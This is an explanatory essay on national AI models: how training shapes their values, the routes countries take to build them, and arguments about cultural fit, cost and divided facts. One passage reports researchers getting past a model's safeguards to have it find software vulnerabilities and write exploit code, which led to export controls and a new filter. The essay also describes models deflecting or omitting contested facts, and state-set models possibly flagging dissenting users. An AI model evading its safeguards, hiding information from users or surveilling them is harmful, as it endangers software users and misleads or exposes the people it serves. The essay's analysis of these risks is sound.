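# Could national AI models split AI values along national or cultural lines?

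## National AI models and how a model comes to express values

A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. A national model is a language model that a country's own institutions or companies build or adapt, and present as that country's alternative to foreign ones. Officials and vendors mostly say "sovereign" where this text says "national". *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, counts one government-backed "sovereign AI" project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by the middle of 2026. Most of them fund data centres and chips, but about a third build or adapt models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the CNAS index on which the count is based.

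Many sponsors of national AI models want a model that is located in their country and also fits its language, law and values. Whether they get one depends on where a model's values come from.

### Where a model's values come from

Values enter at four points, and different people can control each of them.

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every possible token. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. According to CNAS, A.X K1, a Korean model from a consortium led by SK Telecom, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens over about 73 days.

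If 70% of the sentences beginning "A good daughter" in such a collection continue with something about looking after her parents, a model that predicts well will give such continuations a probability of around 70%. With another collection, the figure might be 20%. The choice of which websites and books to include is enough to produce this difference, even if nobody makes a decision about daughters. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of English in the training text of two American models, GPT-3 and Llama 3, at roughly 92–95%. Training a model on text in another language does not necessarily give it the values of that language's speakers. The same paper cites earlier research that found Western biases even in models trained entirely on Arabic text.

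Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, then have people or another model compare pairs of answers, and train it further to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. The guidelines for those comparisons strongly affect which values the model expresses. If they penalize any answer that advises a grown daughter to put her career first, the model will give that answer less often, however likely pretraining had made it. Most refusals also come from post-training, where the model learns which questions to decline, either openly or by deflecting them.

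The last two points lie outside the model. A company that puts a model into an app usually adds hidden instructions before the user's text, such as to answer in Thai, be polite, or avoid discussing elections. These instructions don't change the model's parameters, and an employee can rewrite them in a minute. Filters are separate programs that check the question before the model receives it, or the answer after the model produces it, and can block or replace either.

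Some developers publish their models' parameters, or "weights", so that others can run and retrain them. A downloaded copy of such an open-weight model includes the results of pretraining and post-training, but not the developer's instructions and filters. The same model may therefore answer a question on a laptop and refuse it on the developer's own website, so test results can depend on where the model is run.

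### What counts as a national model

Chae and colleagues looked for an accepted definition of a sovereign model and found none. They reviewed policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government initiatives to see how people use the term, and settled on three criteria:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public money.
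2. The training data come from the country, or the developers select them to reflect its languages, culture and values.
3. The developers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred ones.

The third criterion concerns how people present a model rather than the model itself. It also excludes the leading American models almost by definition. GPT-4o and Llama 3 serve as the paper's "non-sovereign" baseline, although Americans built them at home from mostly English text. Mistral's models from France and Alibaba's Qwen from China do qualify, and developers in other countries build on both, so one country's national model can be the foreign base for another's.

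The CNAS index uses a different definition, which requires government backing and material public investment, so a private company's model could meet all three criteria above and still be left out. Counts of national models therefore depend on the definition used. None of these definitions requires a model to suit its country, and when Chae and colleagues tested for this, the results were mixed.

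### Four routes to a national model

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of national projects written with Ukraine in mind, describes two technical options: developing a model from scratch or fine-tuning (further training) an existing one. A government can also bring in a foreign company to do the work, or legislate what domestic models must be like, and these routes matter just as much for values.

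Training from scratch gives a country's developers control of all four points at which values enter. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports a recent case, in which an Indian company pretrained Chariot-1 from scratch in India under a state programme. Its developers made a shared alphabet that maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 letters. By their figures, Indian text then takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's method, so processing it takes less computation. The shared alphabet does not determine which values the text carries.

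Further training of a foreign open-weight model costs far less. Chae and colleagues note that Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model both began as Meta's Llama 3. Their developers then trained them on selected Thai or Nordic text. More recently, CNAS found that projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates were built on Alibaba's Qwen. With this approach, the national team controls post-training, instructions and filters. It can also add its own pretraining text, but somebody else chose the text the model was first trained on.

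Kazakhstan took the third route, working with a foreign company to localise an existing model, which means adapting it to a country's language, law and customs. Its national model, AlemLLM, received direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and is reportedly based on a proprietary Chinese model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Chinese firm Zhipu AI markets Chinese models to foreign governments, along with the hardware to run them on site. OpenAI also localises its models and sets rules on what a client country may change.

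Russia offers the clearest case of the legal route. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes two categories of model in a law that parliament's lower house passed on 8 July 2026. A Russian legal entity must develop a "sovereign" model, control it throughout its life and host it in Russian data centres. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may contain foreign open-source components. Both kinds must comply with Russian law and with the country's traditional moral and spiritual values. The government may require public bodies and other sensitive sectors to use only these models. *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Гончарук, 2026), in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that President Putin signed the law later in July. The rules for the two categories take effect on 1 March 2027. The law binds developers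 whichever technical option they choose, and a Russian company could meet the "national" standard by retraining a Chinese model.

### How independent these models are

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, treat sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for keeping important decisions in a country's own hands. They judge that almost no country could fully control every layer, from minerals and energy through chips and data to the models. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reaches a similar view from the experience of India and the Emirates, but adds that this doesn't mean most nations must depend on the United States or China. So it makes more sense to ask how independent a project is at each layer than whether it is "sovereign".

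Of the roughly 63 model projects in CNAS's index, 25 name the existing model they build on, including 14 that use Llama. Another 21 train from scratch. Outsiders don't know the base of the remaining 17 or so, which makes it harder to trace those models' values to their source. The number of projects training from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024, but their models are small. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss public model, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's models.

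Dependence on American hardware is harder to escape. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and even A.X K1, which was trained from scratch, was trained on Nvidia chips. *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea survey of national projects, reports that the Indian state is putting $21 million into a start-up called Soket AI. Of this, $17.6 million is computing power, and the company gets a year's use of 1,536 Nvidia chips. One exception is a server that runs a Korean model on a Korean chip, described in International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026), although running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Buying a "sovereign" package from an American vendor does not solve the problem either. Such packages give countries more say over location and jurisdiction but not over the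 underlying technology, according to a Stanford report summarised in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026).

These dependencies, though, affect a model's values very differently. Whoever controls the supply of chips, or the cloud service that rents them out, has serious power because they can slow or stop a project, but the same model will give essentially the same answers on anyone's hardware. A base model comes with tendencies from its pretraining and post-training, and these can shape its answers to questions such as what daughters owe their fathers. How far a national team can overwrite those tendencies has to be tested by experiment.

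It therefore matters who makes the best base models, and the best open-weight ones are now Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match a leading closed model's score. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. CSET ranks Chinese models in nine of the top ten places for quality among open models. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* reports that Qwen and DeepSeek, another Chinese family, dominate the use of open-weight models worldwide, and warns Europeans that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

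This seems to conflict with Llama's lead in the CNAS index, but the difference is probably due to timing. The index covers government projects since 2023, and very few of them used Chinese base models before 2025. If new projects pick the best free model available, more of them will start from a Chinese one. But Beijing has drafted export controls that CNAS thinks may signal a shift in the government's long support for open weights. If Beijing restricted releases, countries would keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for new ones.

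### Three things that "different values" can mean

People who say that two countries' models have different values may mean that the models differ in their priorities, their factual claims, or what they leave out.

A woman tells two AI models that she has been offered a good job abroad, but her father can no longer live alone. Model A suggests that she take the job and pay for a carer, while Model B suggests that she stay and look for work nearby. Both answers may mention the same considerations, and neither contains a mistake that she could correct by looking something up. They differ in priorities, giving different weight to her career and her duty to her father.

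Now someone asks how many people died when soldiers cleared a protest from the capital's main square thirty years ago. Model A estimates 400 and cites hospital records, while Model B answers that nobody died. The models differ here over *facts*, so at most one answer is right, and respect for local culture doesn't affect which one.

Suppose a student asks two AI models what critics said about the president's pension reform. Model A sets out four objections. Model B declines to answer or, less openly, writes three paragraphs on the history of pensions. B's answer differs by leaving out the criticism, not by saying anything false or ranking one value above another. An open refusal at least tells the student that something is missing, but she would notice the deflection only if she already knew that the reform had critics.

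Each kind of difference needs its own test. Researchers often compare models with the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks people in many countries questions such as how important family, work and religion are in their lives. These questions measure priorities, so a model could match its country's respondents exactly and still deny the deaths in the square. Counting refusals shows when a model openly declines to answer, but not when it deflects. The causes also differ. A filter that only blocks answers can create only silences, whereas pretraining and post-training can produce differences in priorities, silences and factual claims. Whether divergence is acceptable may also depend on the kind, since someone can consistently welcome models that weigh family and career differently and object to models that give different death tolls for the same event.

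Answers to real questions often mix facts, contested judgements and omissions. When two models are asked which country a disputed island belongs to, their answers involve a fact (who administers it) and a contested legal judgement (who has the better claim). There may well be an omission too, if one model mentions only its own government's case. Repeated omissions can have much the same effect as claims of fact. A student who asks about the pension reform ten times, wording the question differently each time, and never reads about a critic may reasonably conclude that there were none.

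## The case for national models

Supporters want national models for four reasons. A few foreign companies now set the defaults for what people read about their own society, those companies serve small languages badly, a people has a claim to decide its own public norms, and a foreign government can cut off access. These reasons call for different remedies. A country that fears only a cut-off could keep a copy of a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, but that would not help citizens who object to foreign norms.

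### Foreign defaults

According to *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Qatar's national AI system, leading image models mostly generate Western people, food and scenery when a prompt such as "a family at dinner" doesn't specify a place or culture. When a user does ask for something Middle Eastern, the models tend to get clothing, skin tones and landmarks wrong.

Text has defaults too, though they are harder to spot. Suppose a Moroccan student asks a chatbot why her country became independent. The developers' choices about training affect which causes the answer lists first and whom it names. In a library she could compare several books and look up who wrote them. The chatbot gives her one answer with no byline, and it gives her classmates much the same one. The worry is that if a handful of companies in two countries supply most chatbots, Moroccans will gradually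 learn to see Morocco as those companies' models describe it.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times that AI models are shaping people's cultural understanding of the world, and that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways" (quoted in Gardels, *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*). Mensch is not a neutral source, since his company sells an alternative to American models. But France is a useful test case because it has so much in common with the United States. If defaults set in California fit France imperfectly, they probably fit Qatar or Indonesia worse.

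In *ALLaM*, the paper on Saudi Arabia's national model, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) go further, warning that models trained mainly on English could lead to "slow and irreversible manipulation of regional identities". They give no evidence for "irreversible", and Hollywood films have reached most of the world for a century without replacing regional identities with an American one. The best reply is probably that people know a foreign film is foreign but may not notice a model's foreign assumptions, and that they ask models for personal advice, such as whether to move out of their father's house. The argument still requires that large models lean Western, which comparisons with value surveys broadly support, and that their answers change what people think or write.

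### Small languages

A language can have many speakers but relatively little text for training models. Abbas and colleagues put English at about 46% of web text and Arabic at about 0.5%, although more than 400 million people, roughly one in twenty worldwide, speak Arabic.

The shortage of text affects how models split words into tokens, because developers choose a model's token list to suit the text they have most of. Bari and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 often splits Arabic words into single characters. Arabic sentences therefore take more tokens than they should, which raises the cost, as with Indian scripts, and leaves room for less text in each conversation. To fix this, they built a separate token list from Arabic text and added the missing tokens to Llama 2's list. They set each new token's starting value to the average of the values for the fragments it replaced, and the model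 learned Arabic much faster than it did with random starting values.

Safety can suffer as well. In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) translated five English safety tests into Arabic and ran filters on both versions. They scored each filter from 0 to 1, taking off points for missing harmful answers and for flagging harmless ones. MD-Judge scored 0.85 in English but only 0.29 in Arabic, and WildGuard scored 0.86 and 0.57. The Qatari team's own filter, trained on both languages, scored 0.83 and 0.82. This is good evidence that a product can work well in English and fail in Arabic without its English-speaking makers noticing. However, PolyGuard, a filter made for many languages rather than for one country, scored 0.83 in Arabic, so a foreign company can also fix the problem by training on the language.

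Whether a large company will support a smaller language well depends largely on money. Pak-Sun Ting, the founder of Votee AI in Hong Kong, says in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) that "the whole AI revolution is in English and Mandarin". Hong Kong's schools, hospitals and police work in Cantonese, and he considers AI that can't handle those settings essentially useless. Cantonese has around 80 million speakers, so a large company might eventually find it profitable to support. The language argument for national models is stronger for Romansh, which a few tens of thousands of people speak in the Swiss Alps, because no company will ever make much money from it.

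### The right to decide

In a 2026 report, Abbas and colleagues describe a filter that rates answers separately for harmlessness and cultural fit. Some of the answers they class as safe but culturally misaligned are ordinary by American standards. A user asks in Arabic whether sex before marriage is permissible, and the model answers that it is a personal choice and entirely acceptable if both people consent. Another user asks whether to keep away from parents who disapprove of how the user lives. The model answers that the user may set boundaries to protect their mental health and owes nobody access to their life. A third wants to make a Caribbean cake and gets a recipe for one soaked in rum.

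Someone can defend a people's right to decide even if they don't think the Qatari view of these answers is the better one. Countries set their own school curricula, drinking ages and broadcasting rules, and most people would object if a foreign company set them instead, even if it chose well. When millions of people take questions about family and religion to an assistant, its usual answers begin to work as similar public norms. On this view, the people who live with those norms should have the final say over them, a claim that political philosophers discuss as self-determination.

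The argument is weakest in assuming that whoever writes the guidelines speaks for a whole people. Even the raters who judged answers for cultural fit in the Qatari study agreed only moderately, at 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The argument also has no stated limit. Gardels asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort China's models, and Lee replied that different cultural zones will censor different things. Gardels also quotes a 2023 Chinese rule that requires AI output to embody "core socialist values" and forbids content that subverts state power. A government can defend that rule in the same words the Qatari team might use about the rum cake. Anyone who accepts one defense and rejects the other needs a further principle, such as that citizens must have had a real say, or that a country may set norms but not facts.

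### Access that another government can cut off

Until June 2026, losing access to foreign models was a mostly hypothetical risk. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released its most advanced model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw both (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

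Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, in the United States or abroad, with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. It trained a new filter against the technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

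The models had been available for only three days when access ended, so few foreign customers can have depended on them yet. A similar order against a model that foreign hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage, and those customers would have no vote in the country that issued it. A European Commission spokesman called the episode another illustration of why Europe needs technological sovereignty, according to New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026).

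Something similar happened with OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor reports that OpenAI accepted this but did not want it to become the long-term default. By October, the administration had still not published its framework for such releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and says outsiders cannot tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

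This is a weaker argument for national models if countries have other models they could use. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the quick reversal as a sign that such controls are hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to another company's model the same day. A government that wants more security than switching provides can download an open-weight model.

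The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes Indian proposals for a national fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, alongside calls to use open and Chinese models. Using those models would be much cheaper and would deal with a loss of access just as well, though a model built on a Chinese one might inherit its tendencies. Dependence on foreign models is therefore a strong reason for a country to hold a model at home, but not by itself a reason for that model to express national values.

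### What the projects promise

Some national projects put language and local knowledge first. The name of Singapore's SEA-LION stands for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network. India's BharatGen covers the country's many languages, and Portugal's Amália is for European Portuguese, which has much less text online than Brazilian Portuguese. Native speakers can check whether such a model writes their language properly and answers questions about their poets and tax forms correctly, but a model that passes these tests could still give the same advice about careers and fathers as an American model.

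Switzerland's Apertus began with the same aim. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say they trained the model on text from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it not in English. But they also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of eleven articles, based on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. When training the model on uncontroversial questions, they used an existing model to score its answers. For controversial questions, they had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate how well each candidate answer fitted the Charter on a scale from 1 to 9, then compare the best five in pairs.

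Most of the Charter could have come from any country, including its calls for accuracy, the prevention of harm and honesty about being an AI. The article on collective decisions is more distinctively Swiss. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones and careful steps over abrupt change. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the articles and, excluding neutral answers, 97.3% of responses were favourable. The team concluded that the Charter captures shared Swiss values, but support was weaker for the article on collective decisions. Only 61% of respondents wanted a chatbot always to follow it, compared with 91% for the article on preventing harm, and it came near the bottom when they ranked the articles by importance. The survey also didn't include people in other countries, who might have agreed with the Charter just as much.

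Fanar's developers write in the 2026 report that owning every stage "enables alignment with national values", and that they have no dependency on external AI providers. Yet they built the current model by continuing the pretraining of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 on about 120 billion tokens, rather than training a model from scratch. Their claim of no dependency can therefore only mean that Google isn't involved in running or retraining the model now.

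ALLaM, the Saudi model, is meant to reflect more than Saudi values. Bari and colleagues say that it should support the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world. HUMAIN (2025), the state-owned company that now runs it, advertises a later version as "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage". Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that more than 600 experts and 250 evaluators helped align this version with Islamic values. Arabic speakers and Muslims are different groups, since millions of Arabic speakers are Christians and most Muslims don't speak Arabic, and neither group is a nation.

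The text behind the original models is less local than promised. More than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped assemble ALLaM's data, according to Bondarenko and colleagues. But Bari and colleagues had only 270 billion tokens of text written in Arabic. They doubled this by machine-translating English books, web pages, research papers and Wikipedia articles, so half of the Arabic the model learned from was translated from English.

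### Whether they are worth the money

Critics say national models cost too much for what they deliver. The Guardian's *Governments are spending billions on their own ‘sovereign’ AI technologies* (2025) reports warnings from experts who would rather spend the money on regulation, data security and skills. Tanner and colleagues also raise the risk of stranded investment, where a state pays for a system but its citizens keep using a better foreign one.

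National models vary enormously in price. Ting told Gordon that Votee trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. Bari and colleagues estimate that the ALLaM models took 5 million hours of processor time, which would cost $10 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The fund proposed in India would pay for 500 ALLaMs or 20,000 Cantonese models every year. A government spending that much is trying to keep up with the leading American companies, and the critics are probably right that most countries would fail. Adapting an existing model risks far less money.

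The Fanar results show most clearly what a country gets from adaptation. Abbas and colleagues compared their model with other Arabic-centred models and with foreign ones, including Google's assistant version of Gemma 3. Higher scores are better, and each column has its own scale.

| Model | Arab cultural fit | Conversation in Arabic | Conversation in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar (Qatar) | 4.32 | 9.25 | 6.12 |
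| ALLaM, small version (Saudi Arabia) | 4.10 | 8.51 | 4.62 |
| Jais 2 (United Arab Emirates) | 3.30 | 8.84 | 5.63 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 3.34 | 9.77 | 7.24 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 3.49 | 9.45 | 7.58 |

Fanar does much better than Gemma on cultural fit but somewhat worse on conversation, even in Arabic. The Qatari team that built Fanar ran these tests itself, so the conversation result, which goes against its own model, is the more believable one. That result also weakens the language argument for national models when it comes to general conversation in Arabic, where the foreign models are already ahead. Jais 2, an Arabic-centred model more than twice the size of Gemma, scored slightly lower than Gemma on cultural fit, so a model built in the region won't necessarily fit the culture better than a foreign one.

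Whether a gain in cultural fit is worth some loss of ability depends on the job. Ting argues that governments, his likeliest customers, don't need the most powerful models. That seems right for tasks such as answering questions about school enrolment in Cantonese or translating confidential documents, as one Swiss canton does with Apertus. It is less convincing when the aim is to avoid dependence on foreign models, because a weak model would be a poor substitute if a country lost access to a strong one. Low cost also has a drawback, since the affordable projects mostly start from someone else's model and its tendencies. Pooling money with neighbours, which some of the Guardian's experts favour, would avoid that problem but would require several countries to agree on one set of norms.

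### Culture as a cover for industrial policy

Critics also suspect that governments use "culture" to justify subsidising local companies. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026), for example, presents Qatar's AI programme as a way to protect the nation's identity, but most of the article is about a partnership with the American company Scale AI, scholarships, careers and a pay supplement for government computer engineers that rises from 35% to 75%. Only one sentence covers joint research on AI ethics and Arabic culture. Gordon says that in the Middle East and much of Asia, "sovereignty" is mainly about protecting local industry. When HUMAIN launched its chatbot in 2025, Arabian Business quoted its chief executive on technology rooted in Saudi values and built "by Saudi talent". Gordon reports that a year later the company unveiled an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

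The cultural case for national models can still be true when their supporters also have economic or security motives. France subsidises its film industry partly to protect jobs, and the films are still French. Tanner and colleagues list economic value and national security among the motives for AI sovereignty, alongside language, law and norms, and treat many of these aims as legitimate. Amazon, Google and Meta have an opposing interest because they stand to lose customers to national models. All three are among the donors that Tanner and colleagues disclose, though according to the report, donations did not influence its conclusions.

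Looking at what a project has done about values is more useful than guessing at its sponsors' motives. The Apertus team published its Charter and the survey results, including the unflattering ones. The Fanar team published examples of answers it considers culturally wrong, so a Qatari who disagrees can say so. Reporting the number of experts who refined a model for "Islamic values" gives outsiders much less to dispute.

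## The case against national models

High costs and disguised subsidies would make national models wasteful. A more serious objection is that they could work exactly as intended and still do harm, because people in different countries would stop sharing the facts they need in order to argue with each other. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, gives the fullest version. He warns of "national LLM bubbles" (LLM stands for large language model) and of rival AI fact-checkers that generate "incompatible truths". Other writers supply other parts of the argument, which has five steps when put together:

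1. A state gains control over how developers train or tune the country's models.
2. Those models repeat the official account of events as if it were a neutral answer.
3. Citizens mainly consult their own country's model.
4. People in different countries lose the common facts they could argue from.
5. Governments find it harder to bargain over war, trade or the climate.

Suppose a patrol boat sinks a fishing boat from a neighbouring country. The most widely used chatbot in the patrol boat's country tells people that the crew had entered foreign waters and ignored two warnings, while the one in the neighbouring country tells them that the crew was fishing in its own waters. A year later the two governments meet to divide the season's catch, and each answers to a public that thinks the other country lied about the deaths.

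All five steps are empirical claims that evidence can count against. The argument also depends on the value judgement that shared facts matter more than whatever a country gains by shaping its own models' answers.

### How far states control the answers

Russia fits the argument best. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes the new law as an exchange in which developers get state support, a voice in AI policy and possibly protected markets if they meet rules on ownership, data storage and official values. The leading developers, Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS, all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (Atlantic Council, September 2026) adds that the state checks a model before recognising it as "sovereign" or "national". Developers therefore have a reason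 to make their models refuse or leave out more than the law demands.

The evidence for state control is thinner elsewhere. The team behind Switzerland's Apertus, for example, wrote its own charter. Even in Russia, the state may not control pretraining. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, T-Bank built its models on Alibaba's Qwen, which it says costs up to 90% less than training from scratch.

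The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, traces the problem to data rules in *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026). It argues that the European Union regulates data to protect privacy, China regulates it to control information, and the United States has few federal rules. Over time, these regimes could produce different and even contradictory bodies of text. Models trained only on nationally approved text would then absorb each country's prejudices about its rivals. Cleaning the data wouldn't help, because the differences would be deliberate.

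That argument is convincing about China but much less so about Europe. A privacy law may keep a patient's records out of a training set, but it doesn't change which accounts of a war the set includes. Many national models, including Fanar and ALLaM, also learn from foreign text.

To divide people over facts, control also has to make models give a rival account, not just refuse to answer. Asmolov reports journalists' experiments in which Russian models often refused to discuss sensitive topics, while Chinese models more often repeated the official narrative. The Chinese pattern is the greater threat to common facts, because a user whose chatbot declines to discuss the patrol boat has no account of the sinking, but she doesn't have a false one either, and she may look elsewhere.

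Fact-checking could make that threat worse. Asmolov describes fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government who correctly identified AI-altered protest photographs, but wrongly presented them as proof that the West had staged the protests. Russia also has a state-sponsored fact-checking network, and the head of the state news agency TASS says that it uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not as evidence that the system works. If it did work, a user who doubted the official account could ask for a check and get the same account back, labelled as verified.

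### Why a model differs from a state newspaper

Governments have run newspapers for centuries, but critics of national models argue that a model would be worse, partly because its users can't see the sources behind its answers. A reader of a state newspaper sees its name at the top of the page and probably knows who owns it. A model is trained on that newspaper along with millions of other texts (researchers have found Chinese state media in the training data of Western models), and its answers don't show which ones they draw on.

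Asmolov contrasts this with Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts, so readers can see that people disagree. A model's makers settle such disagreements out of sight, and users often take the result as neutral. Regulators have a similar difficulty. They can ask a newspaper which editor approved an article, but *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that generative AI has "no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review".

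A chatbot's answer is also more personal than a newspaper article, which is the same for every reader. The chatbot replies to the question as the user put it, at her level, and responds when she objects. In The Cipher Brief's *Your AI Isn't My AI*, the consultant Bob Pearson cites a 1996 book in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people apply social rules to computers. He expects fluent, sympathetic chatbots to strengthen that habit. For the daughter of a drowned fisherman, asking a chatbot what happened may feel more like talking to a well-read friend than reading an editorial. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the chatbot changes her mind more than an editorial would.

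Pearson worries mainly about omissions. He imagines two colleagues who put the same question to two systems and get materially different answers, and "neither will know what was left out". At a newsstand, readers can see on one front page what is missing from another, but a chatbot user sees only one answer. Pearson expects the problem to get worse as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, gather and summarise much of what people read at work. Mistakes in Hindi or Portuguese may also last longer, because outsiders check those answers less than English ones.

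But Pearson's argument applies to any set of differing models, whoever builds them. His two colleagues could work in the same office in Ohio and use products from two American companies. National models add a further danger only if a government decides what to leave out and every model its citizens can easily reach leaves out the same thing.

### Which models people use

The available figures don't support the assumption that citizens mainly consult their own country's model, even in Russia. On 2 December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told political consultants that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. Yet according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), his own count was that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. If citizens keep preferring foreign models, the public money spent on national ones is wasted, but people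 in different countries still share a common set of facts.

But governments can change what people use. Meduza reports that Russia has made Western chatbots harder to reach without banning them, and Asmolov says officials have begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The state can also require public bodies and sensitive sectors to use only approved models, although Xinhua reports that existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

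Schools may matter more than offices, because pupils don't choose their software. Harjeet Singh, a master's student in Moscow, worries in Modern Diplomacy's *From Big Brother to Brave New Algorithm* about censored models that assess classroom work. If such a model marked essays about the patrol boat, a pupil could learn the official account without ever asking the model a question, because she would see which version earns a good grade.

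Russians seem open to using both kinds of model. RB.RU's *Россияне ждут от ИИ понимания культуры страны* (2026) reports a survey in which 53% were willing to use a domestic model on equal terms with a foreign one, and 56% said they would give up a model that ignored local culture. Rapoport's figure is a better guide to what people do now, because the survey asked what they would do.

### From different facts to harder bargaining

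The Policy Center for the New South expects antagonistic models to deepen mistrust among officials, businesses and the public, which would make conflicts harder to resolve. In the fishing dispute, voters would see a minister who gave up part of the catch as rewarding the people who killed the crew. The Policy Center also describes a more direct danger, since armed forces increasingly use AI to analyse information for commanders. A model biased against a rival country could contribute to an escalation that nobody wanted if humans didn't check its output carefully.

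This is the least tested part of the argument. The Policy Center gives no example of talks that failed because two publics had consulted different models. Governments also have satellites, spies and lawyers, so they don't need a chatbot to establish facts such as where a boat sank. Many negotiations are hard because interests conflict, even when both sides agree on the facts. For example, two countries can accept the same figures for fish stocks and both want the larger share.

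The Cold War is also a partial counterexample to this view. American and Soviet citizens read very different accounts of the world, yet their governments signed major arms-control treaties, including one in 1987 that let each side inspect the other's missile sites. Shared procedures for checking particular facts partly made up for the lack of a shared press. The argument would be stronger if researchers could show that differences between models make voters less willing to accept a compromise.

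The Policy Center's reasoning also provides an argument for national models. It warns that developing countries without their own models will have to use American or Chinese ones, which could pull public opinion towards one of the two powers and make it harder to stay neutral. A country in that position might reasonably prefer its own model, even if it is biased.

### Selling state-controlled AI abroad

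The argument so far is based on each state shaping its own country's models, but the Atlantic Council is worried that Russia will sell its approach to other countries. Promotion abroad is one of the new law's listed aims. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, the deputy head of the state-controlled Sberbank, told Reuters that the bank was looking for customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said that they would cost less and that buyers could adapt them.

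It is unclear whether a buyer would receive a copy of the model that it could run and change on its own computers, or only access to a service in Russia. If it received only access, the Russian provider could control updates, filters and customer data, and could suspend the service. The Atlantic Council concludes that such a deal could shift a country's dependence without ending it. The buyer could also add its own controls, for instance by making the model describe protests as security threats or flag users who ask about the opposition.

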